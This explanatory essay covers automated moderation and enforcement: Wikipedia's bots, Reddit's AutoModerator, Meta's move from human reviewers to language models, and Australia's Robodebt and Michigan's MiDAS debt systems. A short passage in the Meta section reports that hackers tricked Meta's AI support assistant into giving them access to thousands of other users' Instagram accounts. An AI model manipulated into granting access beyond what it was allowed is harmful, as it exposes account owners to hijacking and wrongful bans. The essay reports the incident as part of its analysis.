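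The rules also became harder to change. Editors accepted 27 of 217 proposals for new policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006. In 2011 there were only 16 proposals. Changes to existing policies also became more likely to be rejected, especially when newer editors made them. Bots may have contributed, since changing a rule written into software takes a programmer. But Wikipedia had also introduced a formal process for proposals in 2005, and an encyclopedia that already has many rules needs fewer new ones. Editors can still make major rules. In March 2026 they banned the use of large language models to write or rewrite articles on the English Wikipedia, with a few exceptions.

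### Stopping a bot and replacing it

Any administrator can switch off ClueBot NG by changing one page to "False", whereas Ontario had to pass a law to switch off its cameras. Administrators are experienced volunteers with extra technical powers, and the English Wikipedia had about 1,250 of them in 2017, according to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017). A committee of volunteers has to approve a bot for a specific task before it can edit articles. Any editor can complain to the bot's operator, and an operator who ignores complaints can lose the approval.

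This supervision seems to work fairly well. Geiger and Halfaker found that when Wikipedia's bots undid one another's edits, most of it was routine maintenance rather than the constant fighting an earlier study had claimed. In March 2013, for example, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots in under three weeks to remove links that a new central database had made redundant. Its operator had asked for permission first and explained the plan on a public page.

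Replacing a bot is harder than stopping it. Editors compiled Wikipedia's *Core bots*, a list of bots whose loss would noticeably disrupt the encyclopedia, to reduce its "bus factor" problem. This is the risk that a bot stops working because the one person who understands it has been hit by a bus. For each bot, they ask whether anyone could take over, whether it has several maintainers and whether someone else could run the code. ClueBot NG does reasonably well on these questions because it has two operators and public source code, although the code is difficult to compile, according to its page. A third volunteer wrote the part that detects vandalism.

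The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, has built a tool called Automoderator that reduces this dependence on individual volunteers. Chris Albon of the Foundation explained in an interview that each language community sets its own threshold, the score at which the tool reverts an edit. He thought the Turkish Wikipedia's was about 0.985. But a community needs somebody who can choose a sensible threshold. According to a proposal on Wikimedia Phabricator, many small Wikipedias have very few active administrators and may lack the time or knowledge to configure the tool. Volunteers who watch dozens or hundreds of wikis do much of the anti-vandalism work on these small ones, and the proposal would let them control Automoderator there. That is probably safer than leaving small wikis undefended, but their own editors would get little practice at running the tool.

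Some automation also stops edits before they are made. A study of all 20 million blocks on the English Wikipedia, described in Techdirt's *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia’s Volunteers*, found that blocks had risen sharply because administrators use bots to block proxies, which hide where a user is connecting from, in advance. Vandals use proxies, but so can people with good reasons for privacy. Other editors can find a wrongly reverted edit in the article's history and restore it, but they can't review an edit that a block prevented.

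Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, has no volunteers to take over if its software fails. A language model writes the articles and reviews the corrections that readers suggest. At first it typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes, but the reviews stopped in late April 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found 13,002 suggestions still waiting more than three months later, including a simple note that SpaceX had gone public.

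Grokipedia had people who could have helped, including 13 users who had submitted nearly 40,000 suggestions, more than 40 percent of all those from humans. They had to wait for xAI to act on them, whereas Wikipedia would have let them make the changes themselves. Ontario's cities had the opposite problem, with the authority to act but too few officers.

### Reddit's AutoModerator

Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Its main enforcement bot, AutoModerator, flags or removes posts and comments that match certain patterns. Reddit supplies the software, but each subreddit's moderators write the rules it follows. Facebook, by contrast, relies mainly on automated flagging and paid reviewers to enforce one set of standards.

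If a subreddit's moderators tell AutoModerator to remove every comment that contains a particular slur, it will also remove comments that quote the slur to complain about it. To write a good rule, moderators have to know how their members talk and foresee which innocent comments it will catch. Then they have to look for mistakes and revise the rule as people find ways around it. Researchers have built a tool, ModSandbox, that lets moderators test a rule before they use it.

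Comments that AutoModerator holds back go into a moderation queue with those that members report. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators of more than 400 subreddits. Most said they regularly leave the queue to read the surrounding conversation or check the user's history. Some work straight down the queue, while others start with the most urgent cases or with reports from humans. These moderators therefore still have plenty to judge, even with AutoModerator.

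They get this practice partly because there is far more abuse than they and the bot can remove. *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024) cites earlier research that found only about one in ten antisocial comments on Reddit gets taken down, and another study that estimated volunteers spent at least 466 hours a day moderating the site in 2020. A better bot would spare volunteers much of this work, including some that is bad for their wellbeing, but would also give them less practice.

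The moderators' control has limits, too, because Reddit owns the site. Many moderators depend on browser extensions and scripts that other volunteers wrote, and many prefer a version of the site that Reddit has not updated since 2018. If Reddit withdrew that version or blocked the scripts, moderators would still know their communities' rules but would have to learn new ways to enforce them.

### Whether members still report abuse

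Moderators also rely on ordinary members to report abuse or object to it. Members who assume that a bot will deal with abuse may stop doing either, much as witnesses to an accident may each assume that somebody else has called an ambulance. There seems to be no direct experimental evidence on whether automated moderation has this effect. Members of the surveyed subreddits do still send reports, but they might send more without AutoModerator.

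To test whether a moderation bot makes members less willing to respond to abuse, researchers could show people the same abusive comment in communities with and without a bot, and record how many report it or reply. They could then switch the bot off and see whether members who were used to it react less than members who never had one. Counting reports before and after a subreddit adopts the bot would be misleading, because the bot removes some abuse before anyone sees it. Reports would fall even if members were just as willing to send them.

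The bot's outages on Wikipedia come closest to such a test, and the result is encouraging because people kept undoing damage without it. But reverting a stranger's swear word takes a few seconds and little courage. Telling someone in a heated argument to stop insulting people is more likely to make the speaker the next target, so members might lose that habit sooner.

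## Meta's replacement of human content reviewers with language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays people to review posts, unlike Wikipedia and Reddit. In 2026 it began handing much of their work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Catching speeding drivers takes fairly little judgment, but a content reviewer has to tell a threat from a joke, often in slang. Society therefore has more to lose if reviewers stop practising their work.

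### From fewer removals to fewer reviewers

Meta's first step, in January 2025, was to cut back automated removals. According to *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026), the aim was to make fewer mistakes and concentrate on illegal content and the most severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud.

This was a partial withdrawal of automated enforcement, and the effects seem to have been small at first. Meta measures prevalence, the share of views that go to content breaking a particular rule. According to the news site TechRound, the prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in early 2025. But by a later count from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards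 have led to increased harassment*.

Neither figure shows that users behave worse than before. Meta had also changed some of its rules, and when software removes less, more stays on the site even if people post the same things. Prevalence also depends on the software's settings. On Facebook, the figure for violent and graphic content fell from 0.19–0.20 percent to 0.15–0.16 percent in late 2025 because Meta had adjusted its detection technology, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

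One early use of language models at Meta was removing posts from the queue for human review when a model classified them as harmless with high confidence, TechRound reports. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes Meta's May 2025 statement that the models were "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas."

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, wherever tests showed it consistently outperformed current methods. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the company would rely less on outside contractors, which had included moderators from companies such as Accenture. Meta said that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes, and stopped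 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

The Financial Times reported that by June, language models had taken over about half of all requests for human review. Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises the article, which put the savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that it was doing this to save money and said the models were better.

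The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, wrongly describes the planned cut in human reviews as a cut in staff. If the models take the easy cases first, the remaining cases will each take longer to review, and Meta would have to keep more than a tenth of its reviewers to handle a tenth of the cases.

### One comment from posting to appeal

Suppose a football fan writes on Facebook that somebody should break the referee's legs. Software gives the comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. When Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West did the study reported in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), Facebook hid such a comment from anyone who had not chosen to see all comments if its score passed a certain threshold. If the score passed a higher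 threshold, Facebook deleted the comment at once and sent the fan a warning. A fan who had already broken the rules once recently also could not post for a day.

A comment that scores too low for deletion can still draw reports from other users. Language models are now taking over much of the review that people used to do. Putting these accounts together gives roughly the following path:

| Stage | Who or what decides |
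|---|---|
| Detection | Software scores the comment, and any user can report it |
| Immediate hiding or deletion | Software, using thresholds set in advance |
| Further review | A language model in about half of the cases that people used to handle |
| Appeal over a comment | Usually a human reviewer |
| Appeal over a disabled account | People play "a key role," according to Meta |
| Oversight Board | Its members, in very few cases |

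The entry on ordinary appeals comes from 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times article. Meta's phrase about disabled accounts is vague, since people could play a key role without reading every appeal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta said in March that AI would handle appeals, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's own announcement.

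Some users' experiences cast doubt on whether a person reviews every appeal. A woman who lost her account over alleged child sexual exploitation told ABC7 News, a California broadcaster, that Meta rejected her appeal in less than a minute. A reviewer could hardly have studied her account in that time. Meta reviewed her case again after the broadcaster asked about it, according to *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*.

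Meta accused Camille Hanson, who teaches English online to nearly a million followers, of fraud and deception but never said which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and, Constantin reports, told her she could not request another review. A person may have read her appeal, but she could not answer the accusation without knowing which post it concerned.

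Meta also lets an AI support assistant act on some requests, such as resetting a password. In 2026, hackers tricked the assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson puts the number of accounts at about 20,000, and Constantin puts it at 34,000. Hijacking can also lead to a wrongful ban. After hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, Meta banned them over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent Meta identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the New York Times intervened.

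### Whether deletion teaches people the rules

Automated deletion may have a useful effect on people who do break the rules. Horta Ribeiro and two colleagues studied whether people broke the rules less often after Facebook deleted their comments. They examined 412 million public comments that 1.3 million American adults posted there in English between June and August 2022. One of the researchers, Cheng, worked at Meta.

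Comparing these people with everyone else would be misleading, because people who write threats differ from people who don't. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold. If Facebook deletes comments that score at least 0.90, a comment at 0.901 is much like one at 0.899, but Facebook is far more likely to delete it. If commenters just above the threshold then behave differently from those just below it, deletion is the probable reason.

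Comments below the threshold could still be deleted if users reported them, and other systems could keep comments above it up. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the increase in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and reduced later breaches by 0.06 per person, a deletion would prevent an average of 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12, later breaches.

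These are the estimated effects on people with no recent violations:

| Time since the deletion | Change in comments that Facebook hid or deleted | Change in all comments and posts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.12 | −4.6 |
| 14 days | −0.14 | −5.7 |
| 21 days | −0.20 | −4.0 (not significant) |
| 28 days | −0.19 | −2.0 (not significant) |

People just below the threshold averaged 0.23 hidden or deleted comments in the first week, so deletion roughly halved that number, partly because people posted about a third less. The rate per hundred comments and posts fell only from about 1.8 to 1.3. After four weeks, there was no clear sign that people were posting less overall, but the reduction in breaches remained.

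Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred people from breaking the rules but not from commenting. That seems right for the first weeks. The figures are running totals, and about 60 percent of the four-week reduction came in the first week. The estimates are too imprecise to show how strong the effect still was in the fourth.

Deletion also affected other people in the same thread. In threads that had no more than 20 comments so far, it prevented almost one later breach on average, from a baseline of about 1.5 in threads just below the threshold. Most of this reduction came from other participants. They probably had one less provocation to answer, rather than having learned a lesson, because they could not see that Facebook had deleted anything. The researchers found no clear effect in longer threads.

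None of this looks like crowding out, since people behaved better after the penalty. But the study does not show that they had internalised the norm. They may have feared a suspension, or learned to phrase threats in ways that the software missed, which would have looked like an improvement because the researchers counted only comments that Facebook hid or deleted. The software also kept running throughout, so nobody knows how these people would have behaved without it.

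The results apply to borderline comments under one rule, and the software Facebook used was older than its current language models. The effect of deletion could be larger than measured, because Facebook had hidden most of the comparison comments rather than leaving them alone. Hiding by itself had no detectable effect on behaviour.

That difference is suggestive because Facebook warns authors when it deletes their comments. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also cite earlier research on Reddit in which explaining removals reduced later violations. If people learn from explanations, automation could teach them quite well, since software can explain every removal at almost no cost. A platform misses that opportunity when it bans someone without identifying the offending post.

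### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the move to AI was going badly. According to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, leaving what employees called "skeleton teams." They said the software handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that one employee tried to contact teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta had trouble reaching anyone who could help.

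Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. It added that users could appeal, and called claims of political bias baseless.

Outside evidence gives the critics some support. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. The group can only count cases it hears about, so part of the increase may be due to more people knowing about the group. In October, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, and Meta apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *Metas Willkür unterworfen* that such suspensions often hit queer and progressive accounts.

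Wrongful bans do not necessarily come from the language models. Constantin reports that Meta told the New York Times its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are evidence that Meta corrects mistakes badly, whichever system makes them.

The employees and Meta could both be right. The model may make fewer mistakes than the reviewers it replaced, and the remaining staff may be too few to correct them. A user who loses an account is worse off under that arrangement than under one that makes more mistakes but has someone to respond to the user.

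### What the averages leave out

Meta's statement does not give the error rates behind its percentages. A reduction of 13 percent could mean that the share of wrong decisions fell from 10 percent to 8.7, or from 1 percent to 0.87. An average can also improve while some groups do much worse. Suppose that people and a model each decide the same million cases:

| | Cases | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model |
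|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken languages | 950,000 | 95,000 (10%) | 76,000 (8%) |
| Smaller languages | 50,000 | 5,000 (10%) | 11,000 (22%) |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 87,000 |

In this invented example, the model makes 13 percent fewer mistakes overall, but more than twice as many in the smaller languages. Meta's models may not show this pattern. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. Even a mediocre model could be an improvement in a language that nobody at Meta used to review. But a model can cover a language and still judge its content badly, and only separate results for each language would show how well the models do.

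The same arithmetic applies to rare kinds of posts, such as satire or quoted slurs. Averages also don't show how serious each mistake is. If each wrong decision counts as one error, deleting a harmless comment adds as much to the error rate as closing an account that a family business depends on.

Another of Meta's figures is less reassuring than it sounds. In its *Integrity Reports*, Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. At 200 billion items, that could mean up to 200 million wrong removals. The figure also compares mistakes with everything people posted, most of which was never in danger of removal. If Meta removed 1 percent of all content, and wrongly removed 0.1 percent, one removal in ten would be wrong.

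Software can also make the same mistake many times before anybody notices. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. Human reviewers make plenty of mistakes too, but a thousand of them are unlikely to all start making the same one at once.

Somebody has to decide what the right answer was before mistakes can be counted. In Meta's reports, for example, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. So a change in labelling could raise the figure by about half without any change in what people posted.

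Meta said in the same report that it had begun using AI to help measure prevalence. This could make the measurements more consistent. But if one model enforces a rule and another, trained on the same examples, checks the results, both may make the same mistakes, and the checks would not reveal them.

Meta trained its models partly on decisions that human reviewers had made in appeals, heise online reports. Because slang and code words change, the models need new examples of how people judge them. If people decide fewer cases, Meta will have fewer such examples unless it pays reviewers to judge some cases that it no longer needs them to decide. Critics inside Meta told the Financial Times that the company lacked adequate measures of how well the AI performed, which Meta disputed.

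The comparison with people is fair in that it uses the reviewers Meta actually had, but it does not show what better-supported reviewers could do. Harrison Dupré notes that Meta's longtime contractor in Africa, SAMA, was accused of running a "sweatshop," with poorly paid staff who had to look at extremely disturbing material. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content in particular. Few people would miss that work for its own sake, even if it did keep reviewers in practice.

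### Who could rebuild human review

If the models failed, or if a government required human review again, Meta would need people who know its rules, the languages and the current slang. Many of these people are leaving. The first to go are contractors, whose agreements Meta is not renewing, according to heise online. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 employees to other work. Both figures cover the whole company, but Constantin writes that the people laid off included some who had judged content and appeals.

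Toronto's police had the skills to replace the speed cameras but not the money, whereas Meta probably lacks the skills to replace its language models. It could afford to hire thousands of reviewers, and contractors such as Accenture could presumably recruit them. But new reviewers would need experienced people to train them and settle hard cases, and disbanded teams cannot do that. Written rules would help with ordinary cases, but less with a phrase that is a joke in one town and a threat in another.

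Meta plans to keep some of this capacity. It says experts will design, train and evaluate the systems and make the most complex decisions. These experts could teach others if they keep judging cases themselves and don't simply approve the model's output. A small group can preserve knowledge of the rules, but it could not review posts from billions of users while training its successors.

Authority over the system is also more concentrated than on Wikipedia, where any administrator can stop the main anti-vandalism bot. Only Meta can turn its models off, and it would lose whatever money they save. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and have humans review appeals, but the petition is not binding.

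### Appeals to the Oversight Board and under EU law

Meta created the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews a small number of the company's decisions and publishes its reasons. The Board's rulings on particular posts and accounts bind Meta, but its broader recommendations do not. In 2026 it took its first case about how Meta disables accounts, which involved a ban for targeting public figures. It selected the case on 20 January and published its decision on 4 June (Oversight Board, *Public Comments Portal*, 2026).

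Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* that the Board found "due process concerns" in the way Meta bans accounts. Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook's AI* (2026) quotes one Board member, Michael McConnell, who wrote that users often cannot appeal, or they find the procedure "opaque, impractical or unavailable." The article also reports that Meta promised to respond within two months.

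On the Board, named people still explain in public why a rule does or does not fit a case, and sometimes say that the rule or procedure is bad. The models do not supply this kind of judgment. But at four and a half months for one case, the Board is no substitute for ordinary appeals. Its influence on the rules is also hard to gauge. Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 percent of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025, but that share may include recommendations it never carries out.

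The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users there firmer rights. Platforms must let people complain about decisions such as the removal or demotion of a post. Article 20 bars large platforms like Meta's from settling these complaints by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. This guarantees some human involvement, though one person could supervise many automated decisions. Users can also go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform.

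The DSA also addresses part of the problem with averages. Under Article 42, very large platforms must report how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language, along with indicators of their automated systems' accuracy in each. A regulator who follows those figures over several years could see the number of Latvian-language moderators, for example, falling before none were left. The requirement does not cover languages that aren't official in the EU, such as Amharic and Burmese.

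A formal right to appeal has not guaranteed a useful appeal. In October 2025, the European Commission provisionally found that people appealing on Facebook and Instagram could not explain why they thought Meta was wrong or supply evidence. Even a careful human reviewer handling such an appeal could catch a misreading of the post but would not learn facts the post does not show, such as that hackers had taken over the account.

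On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. Meta must let users explain their complaint in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). It must also make the form for reporting illegal content reachable in two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make these changes. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, considers them superficial and says they do not solve the problem of unjustified account bans.

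## Automated welfare debt collection in Australia and Michigan

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments, many of which had never occurred. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. This evidence showed that officials knew about the scheme's central flaw before the first debt letter went out. In Michigan, a computer system issued fraud findings against unemployed people, and most of those the state later reviewed were wrong.

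### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, which pays them, while employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years. It picked about 20,000 files a year in which a large overpayment seemed most likely. A compliance officer then read each file, asked the recipient about the difference and, if that did not settle it, required the employer to supply details.

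Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. The Royal Commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, describes the process:

1. Software compared the employer's figure with the earnings the person had reported.
2. If they differed, a letter told the person to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure.
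3. If the person did not reply, agreed with the figure or could not explain the difference, the software spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
4. Wherever this average was too high for the benefit paid that fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. It could add a penalty of 10 percent.
5. The department took the money out of the person's current benefits or tax refund, or sent debt collectors.

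Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing for Austaxpolicy, points out that many people on benefits have earnings that vary. He adds that averaging works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $200. (These amounts are invented.) A student works full time for half the tax year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, and claims nothing. She then stops work to study and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She earns $26,000 for the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

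| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $100 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to $5,200, or $5,720 with the penalty, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

She could trigger this debt by truthfully confirming, in reply to the letter, that she had earned $26,000 from her employer that year. The letter would not mention that the software would then average the sum. To disprove the debt, she would need proof of what she had earned in each fortnight, up to five years earlier. But the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for six months, and some employers had since gone out of business. Staff had also deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters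 to push people into replying online.

Many people never replied, often because the department had written to an old address. By 27 January 2017, the online system had issued debts based on averaged income to 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with.

### Five years of warnings

A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law, and its staff objected to the plan from the start. The Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes what became of their objections and of later ones. These are the main warnings:

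| Date | Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers and policy staff advise that averaging may conflict with the law | Human Services removes averaging from its description of the plan |
| Late 2014 | Human Services finds that just over 95% of averaged debts differ from debts worked out by hand | Planning continues |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of the people in a pilot do not respond | A briefing for the head of Human Services goes no further |
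| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, tells her superiors that the process creates false debts | The process continues |
| December 2016 | Journalists, welfare groups and recipients describe wrong debts | Ministers defend the system |
| March 2017 | A tribunal rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | Human Services leaves other people's debts alone |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advises in a draft that averaging is not permissible | Social Services pays for the advice but never has it finalised |
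| March 2019 | Government lawyers say that a court challenge has good prospects | Human Services avoids a ruling and takes six months to get a further opinion |

The objections of 2014 and early 2015 should have reached Cabinet, which had to approve the plan, but the proposal that went to ministers in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. It cleared Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had earlier found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed.

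Taylor, who handled the cases, warned in an email that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists" (quoted in Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). A year later she wrote directly to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, who failed to engage with her concerns.

Public criticism became intense after the department expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. Newspapers reported that some people had first heard of their debts from debt collectors, and that a young man had died by suicide. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, responded partly by using information about individual recipients in the media to discourage criticism. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power.

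The coverage prompted the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, to examine whether the system was legal. Officials at Social Services withheld the 2014 legal advice and supplied a new opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, they falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the plan to deal with it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report accepted that the system was lawful, and ministers cited it against their critics for the next two years.

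Tribunal members were harder to mislead because they looked at individual debts. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ordered the department to recalculate one debt from fortnightly salary records. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not read Carney's reasoning. The department did not mention it in later cases and went on averaging everyone else's income.

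Two women ended this by going to the Federal Court. After Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt on other evidence, hoping the case would end without a ruling. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence. Eight weeks later, on 19 November, the government announced it would stop issuing debts based on averaging alone. It settled with Amato, and the court declared that averaging did not establish her debt.

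The tribunal and the courts reached the same conclusion, but the courts succeeded where the tribunal had failed. A tribunal decision could apply only to one person's case, while a public declaration by the Federal Court would have made hundreds of thousands of other debts very hard to defend.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed claims for unemployment insurance. Between late 2013 and mid-2015, it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93 percent of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). If the error rate was the same for the rest, nearly 50,000 findings were false, but the reviewed cases may not have been typical.

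Michigan's accusations of fraud were also more serious than the overpayment claims in most Robodebt letters. To establish an overpayment, an agency only has to show that somebody received too much. To establish fraud, it must also show dishonesty, and an inconsistency in a database may come from an honest mistake by the claimant or the employer.

The review became public in December 2016, about a year and a half after the period it covered. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, then called on the state to re-examine every case the system had decided automatically in those years. By then, people whose cases were not in the first review had lived with a fraud finding for up to three years.

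### Missing checks or ignored warnings

One explanation for such delays is that automation removed the people who would have noticed the mistakes. Another is that people did notice and their superiors ignored them, in which case automation produced the mistakes but did not cause the delays.

The Royal Commission's findings partly support the first explanation. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that the online phase involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts." The Commission called the removal of people a key factor in the harm. Under the old procedure, an officer would probably have phoned the student in the example, learned that she had worked for half the year, and closed the file.

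In Michigan, reviewers overturned 93 percent of the cases they examined, which also suggests that a human check before each finding might have prevented a great deal of harm. However, the reviewers were looking for errors in a system whose results were already in doubt. A clerk with a long queue and no reason for suspicion might have approved many of the same findings because of automation bias.

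In Australia, though, a lack of checks cannot explain why the problem lasted so long, because the first warnings came before the system existed. False debts also continued during some phases of Robodebt that involved people. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists four versions of the scheme. In the first, which began in July 2015, compliance officers handled cases manually, yet the department's use of averaging rose dramatically. In early 2017, Tudge brought back a manual step before staff could use averaging to calculate a debt. Over the next three financial years, between 52 and 66 percent of debts still involved averaging. Staff involvement did little to protect anyone because staff had instructions to average.

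Tenille Collins, a Human Services official, told the Royal Commission that in December 2016 she had authorised switching off the automatic debts for people who had not replied within 21 days. Her superior, Malisa Golightly, learned of this in March 2017 and, by Collins's account, screamed at her for about an hour. The Canberra Times reports that the automatic debts stayed off until late 2017. So Human Services could pause part of the system without much difficulty, but its leaders did not want to give it up.

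The second explanation therefore accounts better for the delay, but it still understates the role of automation. The department had found 866,857 possible overpayments in three years of records. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, its officers would have needed 43 years to review them. Without software, the same unlawful method could have harmed far fewer people before a court stopped it.

Automation also gave senior officials a motive to ignore the warnings. They had promised savings of $1.7 billion over five years (all Australian sums are in Australian dollars), which they could deliver only if most cases needed no staff. Bringing back the old checks would have meant admitting that much of the money did not exist. Officials who had not made that promise might have been readier to believe Taylor's email.

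The evidence is somewhat biased towards the second explanation, because an inquiry with 958,000 documents will find warnings recorded in emails but cannot find those that officers would have given about cases they never saw. Taylor might have had many more allies if the department had still asked compliance officers to investigate each file.

Perhaps the people who designed Robodebt simply did not understand the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission blames Withnell's conduct partly on his branch's "profound ignorance of social security law and legislation," and partly on rushed deadlines and pressure from Golightly. It thinks competent independent legal advice would very likely have stopped Cabinet from approving the plan without a change in the law. Officials in the branch had misread the relevant section of the law in June 2014, a year before the scheme began, so their ignorance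 was not the result of deskilling by software.

The online system worked so badly that the department later ran short of staff and had to hire many temporary workers to answer enquiries. From 2018 it also used workers from labour-hire companies, because the government did not want to employ more public servants. Some staff told the Royal Commission that they felt unprepared for callers in severe distress and feared giving wrong advice. As with Toronto's police, the shortage resulted partly from budget decisions, and hiring people quickly did not give them the training the work required.

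### The cost of repair

In May 2020 the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but nobody could tell from an average by how much.

Recipients had also begun a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected) on the day the government abandoned averaging. The government settled it in November 2020, as the trial was due to start, and group members received about $112 million in 2022. Their lawyers appealed the settlement in 2024 and reached a new one in September 2025. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. It adds $475 million in compensation, $13.5 million for legal costs and up to $60 million for administration.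 The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, so the average payment would be around $3,800.

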